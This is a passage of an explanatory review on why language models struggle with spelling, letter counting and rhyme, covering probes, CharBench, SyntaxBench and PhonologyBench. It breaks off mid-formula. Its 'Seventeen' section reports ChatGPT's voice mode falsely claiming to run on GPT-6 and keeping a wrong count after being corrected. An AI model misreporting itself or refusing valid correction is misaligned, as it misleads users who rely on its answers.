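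Acharya, Rimal and colleagues (2026), in *Character Information in Language Models*, compared two kinds of prompt in 16 models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. One mentions a word without asking anything ('The word "cat" appears in this sentence.'), and the other asks for a fact about its letters ('The last letter of the word "cat" is'). In all 16 models, when the prompt only mentioned the word, a probe at the word's own tokens could identify its first, last and most frequent letters more accurately than guessing from facts such as the word's length. About 70% of this information was already in the embedding. The amount of information did not grow reliably with model size.

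The question added a separate signal at the answer position, mostly in the second half of the layers, and this signal did grow with model size. The last letter was harder to read there than at the word itself in the smallest Qwen3 model, but easier in Phi-4, which has 14 billion parameters. The probe could not detect word length at the word's tokens beyond what the letters already reveal, but it could at the answer position once the prompt asked for it.

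A readable last letter is compatible with the finding that embeddings contain little beyond the first, because a probe that counts positions from the start of the token would miss the last letter. The last letter often belongs to a grammatical ending, which is one of the clues that Sato and Sasano identified. Acharya and colleagues also included words of several tokens and held out words rather than tokens, so their probe may have recognised a final "aries" from other words. Neither study shows that a model uses the information a probe finds. Together they make it likely that a few letters are directly readable and that the rest need retrieval, which larger models do better.

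### Why spelling arrives late in training

In *The Strawberry Problem* (a research paper with the same title as Electe's article), Cosma, Ruseti and colleagues (2025) used artificial languages to study how long a model takes to learn the letters in its tokens. They generated vocabularies of up to 32,768 "words", each a random string of four, six or eight letters with its own token, and built sentences of 16 words. They then trained small models with ten million parameters on 19 tasks. Seven dealt with whole words, for example removing a word or reversing the word order. Twelve dealt with characters, for example deleting every r or writing the sentence backwards.

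The tasks themselves contained evidence about spelling. Removing a letter from a word left a string that was not in the vocabulary, so the tokenizer split it into single characters. To produce these strings correctly, the model had to learn which characters each token stood for.

On the character tasks, accuracy stayed near zero for a long time and then climbed abruptly. The rise came later for larger vocabularies and for longer tokens, while the word tasks depended much less on either. Wider models learned sooner, as these figures for four-letter tokens show:

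| Model parameters | Steps until character tasks emerge, 8,192 words | The same, 16,384 words |
|---|---|---|
| 10 million | more than 750,000 | more than 750,000 |
| 45 million | 180,000 | 260,000 |
| 150 million | 81,000 | 110,000 |

Cosma and colleagues explain the delay by low mutual information, a measure of how much one thing reveals about another. If *X* is the text around a word and *C* the word's spelling, the mutual information is

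*I*(*X*; *C*) = E[ log *p*(*x*, *c*) / (*p*(*x*) *p*(*c*)) ],

where E stands for the average over the training text. It is zero if the surroundings reveal nothing about the spelling. The authors argue that it is close to zero in practice, because people do not mention the letters of the words they write, much as they do not mention other facts that everyone knows.

The argument is broadly right, but the formula does not quite express it. Each word has one spelling and each spelling belongs to one word, so the surrounding text gives as much information about the spelling as about the word. *I*(*X*; *C*) therefore equals *I*(*X*; *W*), where *W* is the word. That quantity is far from zero, since language models are good at predicting words from their surroundings. Ordinary text lacks passages in which a token appears alongside its own letters, which would let a model learn to connect them.

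For the suddenness they borrow a theory of percolation, which describes how scattered links join up into a network. Picture every token as a dot on the left of a page and every character as a dot on the right. Training gradually draws lines between tokens and the characters they contain. For a while the lines form small, separate clusters. At a critical number of lines, most of the clusters merge into one, and on this theory the model can then generalise to tokens whose letters it has not practised. For tokens of a given length, the training step *t* at which this happens should grow with the square root of the vocabulary size |*V*|:

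*t* ∝ √|*V*|.

Longer tokens have more characters to connect, which delays the point further. Once rescaled by the predicted amount, the training curves for different vocabularies rose at nearly the same point. Doubling the vocabulary should multiply the number of steps by √2, or about 1.41, and the two measurable cases in the table give 1.44 and 1.36.

A good fit does not prove that anything like this network forms inside the model, and the scoring may make the learning look more abrupt than it is. An output counted only if the whole sentence was correct. Sixteen four-letter words contain 64 letters, so a model that got each letter right 95% of the time, independently of the others, would reverse fewer than 4% of sentences without an error. At 99% per letter, it would reverse 53%. Cosma and colleagues reply that less strict measures in earlier work turned upwards at the same point. Sato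 and Sasano, who probed embeddings instead of scoring outputs, saw a gradual improvement, from 61.4% at their first checkpoint to 66.7% at the last. Letter information may build up steadily, with the model able to use it only once there is enough.

Real vocabularies are larger than these. When Cosma and colleagues switched to Wikipedia sentences and the tokenizers of GPT-2 and Llama 2, their ten-million-parameter model never learned the characters. Yet Llama 3, which has an even larger vocabulary, spells most of its tokens correctly, evidently because the model is bigger and was trained on far more text. Vocabulary size is also not the only factor, since Amber has the smallest vocabulary of the four models Hiraoka and Inui tested and spells worst.

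### How models join the pieces of a split word

Many words are split into several tokens, but the model's early layers tend to put the pieces back together. The spelling of these words may therefore be no easier to access, even though the pieces are closer to letters. *From Tokens to Words* (Kaplan, Oren and colleagues, 2024) describes an "inner lexicon", a store of words inside the model that extends beyond the tokenizer's vocabulary.

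The evidence comes mainly from the seven-billion-parameter version of Llama 2. The researchers took words that are normally a single token, such as "cats", and split them into pieces, such as ca|ts. At each layer, they compared the model's internal representation of the last piece with the embeddings of all tokens in the vocabulary. By layer 15 of 32, the closest match was the original whole word in over 80% of cases. When the word contained a typo, the closest match was still the correctly spelled word about 40% of the time. The model thus forms much the same representation from different splits, which helps it understand text but may hinder it in noticing how words are spelled.

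A word that always takes several tokens has no embedding of its own to compare with, so Kaplan and colleagues tested these words differently. They ran the model on a text containing a word such as "unhappiness", which splits into un|h|appiness, and copied the numbers that a layer computed at the final token. Then they gave the model a prompt asking it to repeat a word twice, and inserted the copied numbers where the word should be. The model had never received such an input in training, but with numbers from layers 5 to 7 it wrote out the full word, all its tokens in order, in 64% of cases. For 22.6% of the words the test failed at every layer, so the inner lexicon apparently has gaps.

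Models seem to join the pieces of a word in two steps. In the first two or three layers, the last piece attends strongly to the pieces before it, and afterwards this attention drops by up to 90%. The feedforward parts of the layers, which process each position separately and serve as a kind of memory, then supply the representation of the whole word. Kaplan and colleagues checked this by deleting the few feedforward contributions that matched the whole word, in about 5% of the layers. The model then recovered only 18% of split words like eat|ing, down from 85%, while deleting the same number of contributions at random had almost no effect. When they split the names of countries and asked for the capitals, the same deletion cut correct answers from 88% to 41%, while a random deletion cut them to 74%.

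In *Token Erasure as a Footprint of Implicit Vocabulary Items in LLMs*, Feucht, Atkinson and colleagues (2024) trained simple probes to identify the token at a given position, and the tokens just before it, from the numbers at that position in a given layer. At most positions this information fades slowly. At the last token of a word like n|ort|he|astern, or of a name like "Star Wars", it disappears within the early layers, including the identity of the last token itself. They observed this in both Llama 2 and Llama 3 and interpret it as a sign that the model replaces the tokens with a representation of the whole word or name. The effect is not a reliable way to detect words. Fewer than half of the sequences that their method picked out of Wikipedia with Llama 2 were words or names of several tokens, and with Llama 3 only 5% were.

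"Erasure" may also be too strong a word. Both teams studied the same version of Llama 2, and in the layers where simple probes can no longer identify a word's tokens, the model can still write out all the tokens of most words from the last position alone. The tokens are therefore still stored, but they have to be retrieved rather than read directly. They also remain easier to read at their own positions, since Feucht and colleagues did not see the drop at the earlier tokens of a name.

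If GPT-4's layers process the pieces of str|aw|berry as Llama 2's process split words, they produce much the same representation as they would from the single token for the word, and the split makes the r's only slightly easier to retrieve. Writing the word out one letter at a time helps more, because the letters are then tokens in the model's input and the model only has to count them.

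## Counting and locating letters

A model can spell a word correctly and still miscount its letters. Tokenization affects some parts of the counting task much more than others, so how much it contributed to a wrong answer depends on which part failed.

### From spelling to total

To count the r's in "strawberry" letter by letter, a model has to retrieve the spelling, compare each letter with r, keep a tally and report the total. Tokenization clearly makes retrieval harder. It also complicates the comparison while the letters are still inside a token, because the model has to determine from the token that "berry" contains two r's. Once the letters are separate, comparing them is trivial. Even a model that received single letters would still have to keep the tally. Reporting the total only means choosing "3" over the other digits.

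A model need not spell the word at all, however. Boman (2026), in *Localising Errors in Language Model Inference*, describes a language model as a Turing machine, an idealised computer that reads and writes symbols on tapes. Seven tapes hold, among other things, the raw text, the tokens so far, the model's internal numbers and the scores for the next token. The purpose is to locate errors by changing what is on one tape and checking whether the answers improve. For letter counting, Boman proves a simple proposition. If *D* is decoding, as before, and #ₐ is the number of times the letter *a* occurs, then for any sequence of tokens *t*₁, …, *t*ₙ

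#ₐ(*D*(*t*₁ … *t*ₙ)) = #ₐ(*D*(*t*₁)) + … + #ₐ(*D*(*t*ₙ)).

The number of *r*'s in a word equals the total number in its tokens, because decoding joins the tokens' texts end to end, so each *r* lies in exactly one token. For str|aw|berry, the total is 1 + 0 + 2 = 3.

A lookup table with the count of every letter in every token would therefore be enough for exact counting, so tokenization does not make it impossible. For a vocabulary of 200,000 tokens and an alphabet of 26 letters, the table would have 5.2 million entries, most of them zero, which is small for a model with billions of parameters. Boman claims only that such a table could exist in principle and reports no experiments. A model will not learn the table unless it helps with the model's training task.

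Locating a letter takes more information than adding up its counts, because a model must know the order of the letters in the token that contains it and the length of every token before it. If "strawberry" is split into "str", "aw" and "berry", the last r is at position 3 in "berry", counting from 0. The two earlier tokens have three and two letters, so the last r is at position 3 + 2 + 3 = 8 in the whole word. Letter order and token length are both harder to read from a model's internal numbers than whether a token contains a given letter.

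### Teaching a model to count r's

In *Can ChatGPT Learn to Count Letters?*, Conde, Martínez and colleagues (2025) tested whether further training removes counting errors when the tokenizer stays the same. They asked GPT-4o how many r's were in each of 7,790 English words, and it was wrong on 1,188. They trained it further on a separate set of words, each labeled with its correct number of r's. The retrained model made 57 errors on the original test words. They did the same for the letters a and m, and tested each version on all three letters.

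| Version of GPT-4o | Errors counting r | Errors counting a | Errors counting m |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 15.25% | 12.98% | 11.77% |
| Trained on r | 0.74% | 12.61% | 1.60% |
| Trained on a | 8.42% | 0.44% | 4.85% |
| Trained on m | 5.28% | 13.00% | 0.55% |

Conde and colleagues suggest that the model learns how many r's each token contains, which would be one column of the lookup table. The test words were new to the model, but it had presumably seen many of their tokens, so memorising the count for each token could explain much of the improvement in counting r's.

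The number of r's in a token reveals almost nothing about its m's, so memorizing r counts cannot explain why training on r removed most of the errors on m. GPT-4o must already have stored much of the spelling it needed, and the training taught it to use that knowledge. Training on r and m hardly helped with the letter a, and the paper does not explain why. Still, a few thousand examples can almost eliminate the failure without changing the tokens, which suggests that the model lacked a skill more than information.

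### CharBench

Uzan and Pinter (2026) built CharBench, the largest test of these abilities, from 175,000 strings of four to ten characters. They drew the strings from a collection of ordinary training text and balanced them by length. The four tasks are to count how often a given letter occurs ("s" in "mississippi"), count the different letters in a word, find the position of a letter's first occurrence, and find the position of its last. The models were told to answer with the number alone, so they could not spell the word out first. All seven models date from 2024 or earlier. The table gives results for four of them and the average for all seven.

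| Model | Count a letter | Count different letters | Find first position | Find last position |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 89.5% | 65.5% | 64.7% | 63.1% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 74.5% | 57.3% | 57.9% | 38.7% |
| Llama 3.3 (70 billion parameters) | 61.9% | 43.1% | 34.1% | 20.7% |
| Mistral (7 billion parameters) | 71.7% | 30.6% | 20.8% | 15.9% |
| Average of all seven | 77.3% | 48.0% | 43.6% | 32.4% |

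The famous strawberry question belongs to the easiest of the four tasks. Locating a letter is much harder than counting it, as one would expect if a model can add up counts but represents the order of letters within a token only roughly.

The counting scores may overstate the models' ability, though. In a short word most letters occur only once, so a model that always answered "1" could do well. Mistral counts better than a Llama model ten times its size but does worse on every other task. Its counting accuracy falls more steeply than any other model's as the correct answer gets larger. Both results would make sense if Mistral often answered "1" without counting. Consistent with this, Uzan and Pinter find that the models tend to undercount.

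They then measured how accuracy correlated with properties of the words, on a scale from −1 to 1. For counting a letter, the correlation averaged −0.05 across the models for the number of tokens in the word, −0.21 for the word's length, and −0.31 for the number of times the letter appears. Squaring a correlation gives the share of the variation it accounts for, which is about 9% for the letter's true count and well under 1% for the number of tokens. Models tended to do worse when the letter appeared more times, and the number of tokens hardly mattered.

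Locating letters gives a different result. For GPT-4o, the best predictor of an error was the length of the token containing the letter, with correlations of −0.25 for the first occurrence and −0.26 for the last. Across all seven models, the correlations are weaker (−0.23 and −0.15), and on average token length matters less than the letter's position for first occurrences and slightly less than word length for last ones. Some of the weaker models may be too poor at the task for token length to make much difference.

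The seven models almost never failed on the same questions when counting a letter, but most of them (though not GPT-4o) shared many failures when finding its last occurrence. This suggests that something about the words themselves makes the second task hard.

### The dispute over the cause

Uzan and Pinter built CharBench to settle a disagreement about how much tokenization contributes to character-level failures. They place Zhang, Cao and You (2024) and Shin and Kaneko (2024) among those who consider it crucial, and Fu and colleagues (2024) and Xu and Ma (2025) among those who consider it insignificant. Uzan and Pinter conclude that its importance depends on the task.

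The weak correlation with the number of tokens does not rule out tokenization as a cause of miscounting. All seven models use byte-pair encoding, and the benchmark never gives them the same words split into letters. If tokenization made letters harder to count by the same amount in every word, the number of tokens would not correlate with accuracy. Cutting a word into more pieces could also have two effects that cancel out, because shorter tokens are easier to spell but leave the model more numbers to add. The weak correlation does refute the popular idea that "strawberry" is difficult because the tokenizer breaks it into three odd fragments.

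A direct way to test the role of tokens is to make the tokenizer separate the letters. Zhang, Cao and You did this by inserting extra characters into the words, as did Xu and Ma, but the two groups came to opposite conclusions, according to Uzan and Pinter. Uzan and Pinter object that the inserted characters make the input longer and unlike the text the models learned from. A model might then fail because of the strange format, or succeed because the separators prompt it to go through the letters one by one. These experiments therefore do not meet the substitution test's requirement that only the units change.

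Correlations from ordinary words are also hard to interpret. According to Boman's summary, Fu and colleagues found little effect from how common a word or its tokens are, and stronger associations with the word's length, number of tokens and repeated letters. Long words tend to have more tokens and more repeated letters than short ones, so either side could cite these associations.

*SyntaxBench* (Larni, Nahed and colleagues, 2026) tested eight open models with 2 to 32 billion parameters on English words and on random strings of exactly the same lengths. Tokenizers have few long tokens that match a random string, so they split the random strings into shorter tokens, averaging 1.9 characters compared with 3.2 for the English words. Of 197 comparisons across models, tasks and prompts, 25 showed a clear difference, and in 23 of those the models did better on the random strings. If the models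 relied on familiarity with words, they should have done worse on them.

This is fairly good evidence that long tokens hurt performance, although random strings also differ from words in another way. A model's early layers tend to join the pieces of a real word into one representation, but they have no stored word to match "xqfb".

Larni and colleagues also stress that models became worse at giving the length of a string as the number of tokens grew. Without written reasoning, accuracy fell from 97.7% for English words of one token to 46.2% for those of six or more. It is hard to tell how much of this drop is due to tokenization, because words of six tokens are usually long, and length itself makes the task harder. Accuracy was also highest for single-token words, where tokenization hides the letters most completely. A model can presumably memorise the length of a common token, but for a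 word of six tokens it must add six lengths.

Models can also miscount when the task doesn't depend on seeing the letters inside a word. In *List Counting Failures Are Not One Phenomenon*, Ait Hou, Mankarious and colleagues (2026) asked seven models to count the items in bracketed lists of 3 to 15 items separated by spaces. The models still often failed, and in different ways. Qwen 2.5 with 32 billion parameters tended to replace odd numbers with nearby even ones. In one set of lists, it counted ten items correctly every time but eleven items only 5% of the time. Llama 3.1 with 70 billion parameters usually undercounted.

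When the items were random strings instead of common words, each item took up to about four times as many tokens, yet all seven models were 7 to 24 percentage points more accurate. Ait Hou and colleagues note that random strings are also more distinctive, which may make them easier to keep apart, and they do not claim that the result rules out tokenization as a cause of errors in other counting tasks. The result does show that models can make mistakes in keeping or reporting a tally even when the task doesn't require them to retrieve spelling.

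Language models can also fail at word puzzles by overlooking valid words. Tuck and Verma (2025), in *Orthographic Constraint Satisfaction and Human Difficulty Alignment in Large Language Models*, gave models 58 Spelling Bee puzzles from the *New York Times*. The player gets seven letters and must find words that use only those letters and include a designated one. None of the 39 combinations of model and settings included a word with a forbidden letter in its final answer. The errors were mainly omissions. The models missed "data", "loll" and "acai" in 94% to 98% of attempts, though 83% to 91% of human players found them.

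Tuck and Verma attribute such misses to the models' bias toward typical-looking words. Their analysis rules out the tokenizer as the reason larger models in a family outperform smaller ones, but the tokenizer could still explain the larger gap between families. GPT-5-mini scored more than twice as high as the best Qwen3 model on a measure combining correctness and completeness.

These results do not fit well with either blaming tokenization for letter errors or dismissing it as a cause. The evidence against tokenization as the cause is strongest for tallying, since models also miscount lists whose items are plainly separate. It is weakest for finding a letter's position, where long tokens measurably reduce accuracy. When a model counts a letter in one go, tokens remain a plausible obstacle to retrieving the letters, but the studies do not isolate the size of this effect.

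### Counts that a probe can read

Researchers can also look for the correct count inside a model that has answered wrongly. If it is there, the model did not fail because it lacked information about the letters. In *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression*, Datta, Marreddy and colleagues (2026) searched for the correct count in Llama, Qwen and Gemma models with 2 to 9 billion parameters.

Their prompts ended just before the answer, as in "The number of 'i's in 'distribution' is", and they took the most probable next token as the reply, so the model had a single forward pass to produce it. The correct answer was 1, 2 or 3 equally often across the 10,000 prompts, so random guessing would score 33%. Models without further training for conversation scored about the same. Those from the Qwen and Gemma families nearly always answered "1", while the Llama models spread their answers almost evenly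 over the three numbers. Versions trained to follow instructions reached about 40%, mostly by alternating between "1" and "2". These scores are far below the CharBench average of 77.3%. The models are smaller, but the even split of correct answers probably matters too, because always answering "1" scores only 33% here.

Datta and colleagues then trained probes to predict, from the models' activations, how many times a letter occurs in a word, and tested them on words outside the training data. At the last token of the word, the probes were over 80% accurate in most layers of every model. In the Qwen model with three billion parameters, accuracy exceeded 90% in the early layers for letters within a single token. It dropped below 80% at the end of the prompt, where the model must answer. The probes could read the count whether or not the model then answered correctly.

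To see where the answer went wrong, they used a technique called the logit lens, which converts the numbers at an intermediate layer into probabilities for the next token, as if that layer were the last. They followed the gap

Δₚ = *P*(answer given) − *P*(correct answer)

through the layers. It widened near the end. In the small Qwen model, three components in the last two layers widened it by about 4, 9 and 8 percentage points. In the small Llama model, nearly all of the widening, about 7.5 points, came from the feedforward part of the last layer. Datta and colleagues conclude that the models compute the right count and that late layers then suppress it in favour of a default answer.

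The word "suppress" is stronger than this measurement supports. The measurement covers only prompts that the model got wrong, where the wrong answer must by definition be ahead at the end, so the gap was certain to widen at some point. It may widen late merely because a model's answer forms late. A stronger case for suppression would show the correct answer in the lead, or at least close behind, before the final layers push it down.

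Datta and colleagues also copied internal numbers from one prompt into another that differed in the word or the letter, and measured how far this restored the original answer. One component in the last layer of the small Qwen model made the correct answer less likely, which supports their account. But they found no component that specialises in carrying information about letters to the answer position, and the effects were small and scattered over many layers. This fits a simpler explanation, in which the count reaches the answer position as a weak signal and is outweighed by a strong bias towards answering "1".

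### Readable and used

A probe learns from thousands of labelled examples, so it may do part of the counting itself. It can also use word length as a shortcut, learning that long words with an e often have two, even if the model has not counted the letters. Datta and colleagues tested the probe on new words, which rules out memorised answers but not such shortcuts.

Acharya and colleagues checked for this by comparing their probes with guesses based on simple facts, such as the word's length and the letter asked about. In the counting tasks, they could not establish that the probes did better until they chose examples in which none of these facts gave the answer away. On those examples, probes for the number of different letters in a word were 8 to 10 percentage points more accurate than always guessing the most common answer, in all 16 models. So models hold some information about counts,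 but an accuracy of 80% without such controls probably overstates how much.

Even a well-controlled probe shows only that the information is present in the model. To find out whether the model uses it, researchers must change the information and observe whether the model's answers change.

Ait Hou and colleagues had better evidence of this kind for their lists. When a model answered incorrectly, a probe could still recover the true number of items 85% to 96% of the time, compared with about 7% for a probe trained on shuffled labels. They then tried to get the models to give the correct answer by reversing and halving the output of one late feedforward component. This corrected 20% to 25% of the errors on lists with an odd number of items in two Qwen models, and 5.5% in a Gemma model that makes the same kind of error.

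In the larger of the two Qwen models, the change corrected 84 wrong answers but made 182 correct ones wrong, because it shifted the model's preference from even numbers to odd ones. If it had only let the model output a count it had already computed, it should not have ruined correct answers. *Repeated-Token Counting Reveals a Dissociation Between Representations and Outputs* (2026) describes a similar mismatch when models count repetitions of a token, and Acharya and colleagues attribute the mismatch to a late component that overwrites a count the probe reads correctly. Late layers evidently contribute to these errors, but there may be no general way to fix them.

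The probes leave open whether the information about letters is strong enough, and in the right form, for the layers that choose the answer.

### "Seventeen"

*ChatGPT Straight Up Tries to Gaslight User After Being Confronted* (Landymore, 2026) describes a September 2026 exchange in which a video creator known as Husk asked ChatGPT's voice mode how many e's are in "seventeen". ChatGPT answered three. It then spelled the word aloud correctly, with all four e's, and still counted three. Husk objected several times and pointed out that it had just spelled out four, but ChatGPT did not change its answer.

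The voice mode had also said that it was running on GPT-6. An OpenAI employee replied to Husk that the model was GPT-Live-1, an older voice model that can pass difficult questions to a stronger one but had not done so here. The video is therefore not evidence about GPT-6. In *OpenAI Just Can’t Beat This TikToker*, Dellinger (2026) reports that GPT-Live-1 had answered "two" to the same question in July, when it was new, and had also had trouble with "strawberry".

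In September, the model spelled out each letter correctly, so it had completed the step that tokenization makes hardest. It then either miscounted the letters or never counted them and repeated its earlier answer. The second explanation is plausible because the model had answered "three" before spelling anything, and in ordinary text people who have just stated a number usually stand by it. ChatGPT also kept to its first total in the 2024 strawberry transcript.

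A single viral conversation cannot show how often this happens. GPT-Live-1 processes speech, and its input units may differ from the text tokens of other models, so its first wrong answer is weak evidence about tokenization. Its failure to count letters it had already spelled out is harder to attribute to its input units, whatever they are.

### Written reasoning and tools

The strawberry question has lost most of its value as a test. Dellinger writes that most models now answer it correctly, and that developers may have trained them to do so to avoid embarrassment. Less famous questions are more informative. In SyntaxBench, which tests open models from as recently as 2026, Qwen3.5 gave the exact length of a string 69.8% of the time with 2 billion parameters, 88.0% with 9 billion and 95.8% with 27 billion. These versions answered without written reasoning, after being shown four worked examples.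 Several models also made almost no errors when asked whether a string contains a given letter.

Locating characters in a long text remained very difficult. In the hardest SyntaxBench task, a model must return the characters between two numbered positions in a document of 200 to 500 words. The best result in the tests with four examples was 6.75%, from a model that used written reasoning. A person could do this task by hand, though it would be tedious.

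*SUBTOKENTEST* (Hou, Hu and Zhang, 2026) measured how much written reasoning, in which a model can spell things out, helps with practical tasks that depend on single characters. The tasks include rebuilding a text from a log of keystrokes, masking digits in card numbers and reading the board in Gomoku, a game in which players try to place five stones in a row. DeepSeek-R1 reasons in writing before it answers, while its counterpart DeepSeek-V3 does not. OpenAI's o4-mini always reasons, but users can set how much.

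| Task (share of exactly correct answers) | DeepSeek-V3 | DeepSeek-R1 | o4-mini, low | o4-mini, high | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rebuild text from keystrokes | 0% | 94% | 95% | 98% | 100% |
| Read diagonal lines in Gomoku | 30% | 81% | 42% | 97% | 94% |
| Mask sensitive numbers | 54% | 96% | 86% | 88% | 98% |
| Restore text with look-alike characters | 70% | 77% | 20% | 47% | 91% |
| Encode and decode ciphers | 30% | 43% | 14% | 38% | 40% |

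The two settings of o4-mini give the cleanest comparison because they share the same model and tokenizer. More reasoning raised the score on diagonal Gomoku lines from 42% to 97%. In their written reasoning, the successful models often split rows of the board into single characters before interpreting them. They could do step by step much of what they could not do in one go, which suggests that on these tasks the models had the information but had difficulty accessing it.

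Hou and colleagues attribute the remaining errors partly to tokenization, but they did not test the same tasks with the text split into other units. A long cipher also requires many steps without a mistake, and a model could fail at that even with perfect access to every letter.

The improvement takes many tokens. On Gomoku, o4-mini used about 13,000 tokens at the high setting and about 2,000 at the low one to read a board that a person can read at a glance. Reasoning also doesn't help every model. A small, seven-billion-parameter version of Qwen trained to imitate DeepSeek-R1's reasoning did worse on most tasks than the comparable model without it. When the researchers fixed the length of its reasoning on a task with DNA, RNA and protein sequences, its results were best at around 2,000 tokens and then declined as it repeated itself. Larni and colleagues found a smaller loss in Qwen3.6 with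 27 billion parameters, which recognised palindromes 95.2% of the time without reasoning and 88.6% with it.

A model can avoid most of the difficulty by running code. Uzan and Pinter point out that each of their questions corresponds to a simple Python function, such as one that counts how often a letter occurs in a string. A model with access to a code interpreter only has to write the word and the letter into a line of code. It can write "strawberry" with the same tokens it received, without knowing how any of them is spelled, because the tokenizer turns them back into text before the program runs. The program receives all ten letters and returns 3 as the count of "r". The model still has to recognise that the question calls for a tool and accept the answer.

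## Rhyme and the sound of words

"Though", "tough" and "through" end in the same four letters, but no two of them rhyme. "Through" does rhyme with "blue", "few" and "shoe", which spell the same vowel sound in different ways. Spelling therefore shows only part of how a word sounds, and a language model that writes verse doesn't see the spelling directly, because it receives text as tokens. Smaller tokens would expose the spelling, but a model that received single letters would still have to learn from text alone that "though" rhymes with "go".

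The second obstacle is unusually large in English. *Effects of orthographic transparency on rhyme judgement* contrasts English, in which "weep" rhymes with "leap" despite the different spelling, with Malay, whose spelling has no such inconsistencies. In a language like Malay, a model that can spell two words can largely work out whether they rhyme. Spelling is often not enough in English, so a bad English rhyme is not by itself evidence that the tokenizer is at fault. A clean test of the tokenizer's effect would be to train two models on the same text, one with subword tokens and one with letters, and compare their rhymes.

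### The argument from GPT-3

The writer Gwern Branwen made an early and influential case against the tokenizer in 2020, soon after OpenAI released GPT-3. The model was far better than GPT-2 at parody, satire and most other writing, but had improved much less at rhymes and puns. It could explain what a rhyme was, and its verse seemed meant to rhyme, but the words did not sound right. Branwen argued that byte-pair encoding can give two words that sound alike tokens with nothing in common, so a model has to memorise rhyming pairs one by one. If so, no prompt would make GPT-3 rhyme fluently, and larger models with the same kind of tokens would improve only a little.

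The theory was mainly meant to explain GPT-3's trouble with rhyme, but the supporting evidence came mostly from other tasks. GPT-3 solved anagrams better when spaces separated the letters, and it managed acrostics, poems whose lines begin with prescribed letters, only when the prompt set those letters out. Changing the input this way is a rough test, but it does indicate that tokenization contributed to those failures. For rhyme, Branwen tried spacing out the letters and adding pronunciations in the International Phonetic Alphabet (IPA), which has a symbol for each speech sound, but neither helped as much. GPT-3 may have had too little practice with such formats.

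The prediction about larger models soon failed. In a March 2023 social media thread, JeffLadish (2023) complained that GPT-4 kept rhyming even when told not to. One reply blamed byte-pair encoding for GPT-4's inability to rhyme, and someone responded that GPT-4 could rhyme. Branwen suggested that human raters had favoured rhyming verse during training, and that the models drew on a stock of memorised rhymes. If so, part of the theory would still hold. This explanation can be tested, because a model that has only memorised rhymes should do badly when someone else chooses the word to be rhymed.

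### Tests of rhyme, syllables and pronunciation

*PhonologyBench* (Suvarna, Khandelwal and Peng, 2024) tested language models on three tasks involving the sounds of words. Models had to give five rhymes for each of 300 English words, count the syllables in each of 1,000 sentences, and transcribe 3,000 words into IPA. A rhyme counted as correct if an online rhyming dictionary listed it, and a transcription counted only if every symbol was right.

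| | Rhymes, common words | Rhymes, rare words | Syllables | Transcription, common words | Transcription, rare words |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 69.1% | 46.1% | 23.3% | 51.9% | 38.1% |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 62.4% | 39.6% | 55.3% | 52.7% | 40.2% |
| Llama 2 (13 billion parameters) | 32.4% | 15.6% | 6.9% | 18.0% | 12.6% |
| People | 86.4% | 60.4% | 90.0% | | |
| Pronunciation software | | | | 62.4% | 52.8% |

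GPT-4's rhyming score was 23 points lower for rare words than for common ones, and the two human annotators' score was 26 points lower. Memorising pairs could explain GPT-4's drop, but since the humans had a similar one, the drop does not show that GPT-4 lacked a general ability to rhyme. Its 46% on rare words does not prove that it had this ability either, since it could have memorised rare pairs from rhyming dictionaries on the web.

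Suvarna and colleagues trained Llama 2 further on the common words, but its score on the rare ones barely changed, going from 15.6% to 15.8%. By contrast, practice in counting r's removed nearly all of GPT-4o's errors on new words. This could mean that Llama 2 had no stored knowledge of how words sound for the training to draw on. However, it was trained further on only about 200 common words, so the comparison is loose.

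Among the benchmark's common words, GPT-4 transcribed 58.0% correctly when OpenAI's tokenizer kept the word whole and 49.2% when it split the word. For Claude 3 Sonnet, the figures were 64.8% and 47.3%. Suvarna and colleagues infer that splitting a word loses information about its sound. But the gap is widest for Claude, which does not use OpenAI's tokenizer, so at least some of it probably reflects other differences between the words, such as length. The gap also fits poorly with the view that models struggle with pronunciation mainly because tokens hide letters, since a single token hides a word's letters most completely. Models may store the pronunciation of a familiar word rather than work it out from the spelling.

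The syllable scores partly measure addition. In one response that Suvarna and colleagues reproduce, Llama 2 listed the syllables of each word in a sentence. It gave "meets" and "woods" one too many, and "family's" and "cabin" one too few. These errors cancelled out, so the list added up to the correct total of 16, but the model reported 11. Metre in English verse depends on which syllables are stressed as well as how many there are, and spelling does not mark stress. For example, "present" is stressed on the first syllable as a noun and on the second as a verb.

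These models are now old, but newer ones have had trouble too. *P-CoT* (2025) tested twelve later models on the same three tasks and concluded that they still needed better techniques. *LLMs Got Rhythm?* (Chatzikyriakidis and Natsina, 2026) tested models up to Claude 4.5 in Greek. Claude 4.5 had the best score at identifying rhymes, 54%, when it reasoned in writing. Fewer than 4% of the poems the models wrote unaided were valid. That share rose to 73.1% with the help of a program that derives pronunciation by fixed rules and checks the rhymes, so the models could evidently find suitable words when the program handled the sounds.

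Greek spelling is a much better guide to pronunciation than English spelling, so mismatches between spelling and sound should be a small obstacle in Greek. This makes it more plausible that the Greek failures occur because tokens hide letters from the model. But a shortage of Greek verse in the training text is also a plausible cause, and the experiment did not vary the tokens, so its results cannot separate the two.

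Chinese characters, unlike alphabetic writing, do not spell out their sounds letter by letter. *Phun-Bench* (Yue, Shen and Lu, 2026) tested models on Chinese rhymes, similar sounds and homophones, which many puns rely on. The models were excellent at recalling pronunciations but generally struggled to use this knowledge as flexibly as human speakers do. Neither hidden letters nor missing information about sound can explain this result. The models had stored the pronunciations but had difficulty applying them to a task that did not directly test pronunciation.

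### Speech sounds in Llama 3.2

Subword tokens do not prevent even a small language model from rhyming. The smallest version of Llama 3.2 has one billion parameters, compared with GPT-3's 175 billion, and a vocabulary more than twice as large as GPT-3's. When asked for rhymes, it offers "keen" for "clean" and "back" for "track". *I Have No Mouth, and I Must Rhyme* (McLaughlin, Khurana and Merullo, 2025) investigates how the model finds them.

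Researchers first trained a probe to predict a word's speech sounds from its embedding, using words that are single tokens. The probe was right for about 96% of words, compared with 42% when they replaced the embeddings with random numbers. The 42% score suggests that memorised words or lucky guesses contributed to both figures. The probe also ignores the order of sounds, so it should give the same answer for "cat", "tack" and "act", which contain the same three sounds but do not rhyme. Finally, embeddings contain some information about letters, and letters predict sounds, so the probe may be relying partly on spelling.

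The probe assigns each sound a direction in the space of embeddings, which allowed McLaughlin and colleagues to intervene. If *E* is the embedding of the word to rhyme with, ξ the direction for its vowel and μ the direction for another vowel, they replaced *E* with

*E* + *c*(μ − ξ)

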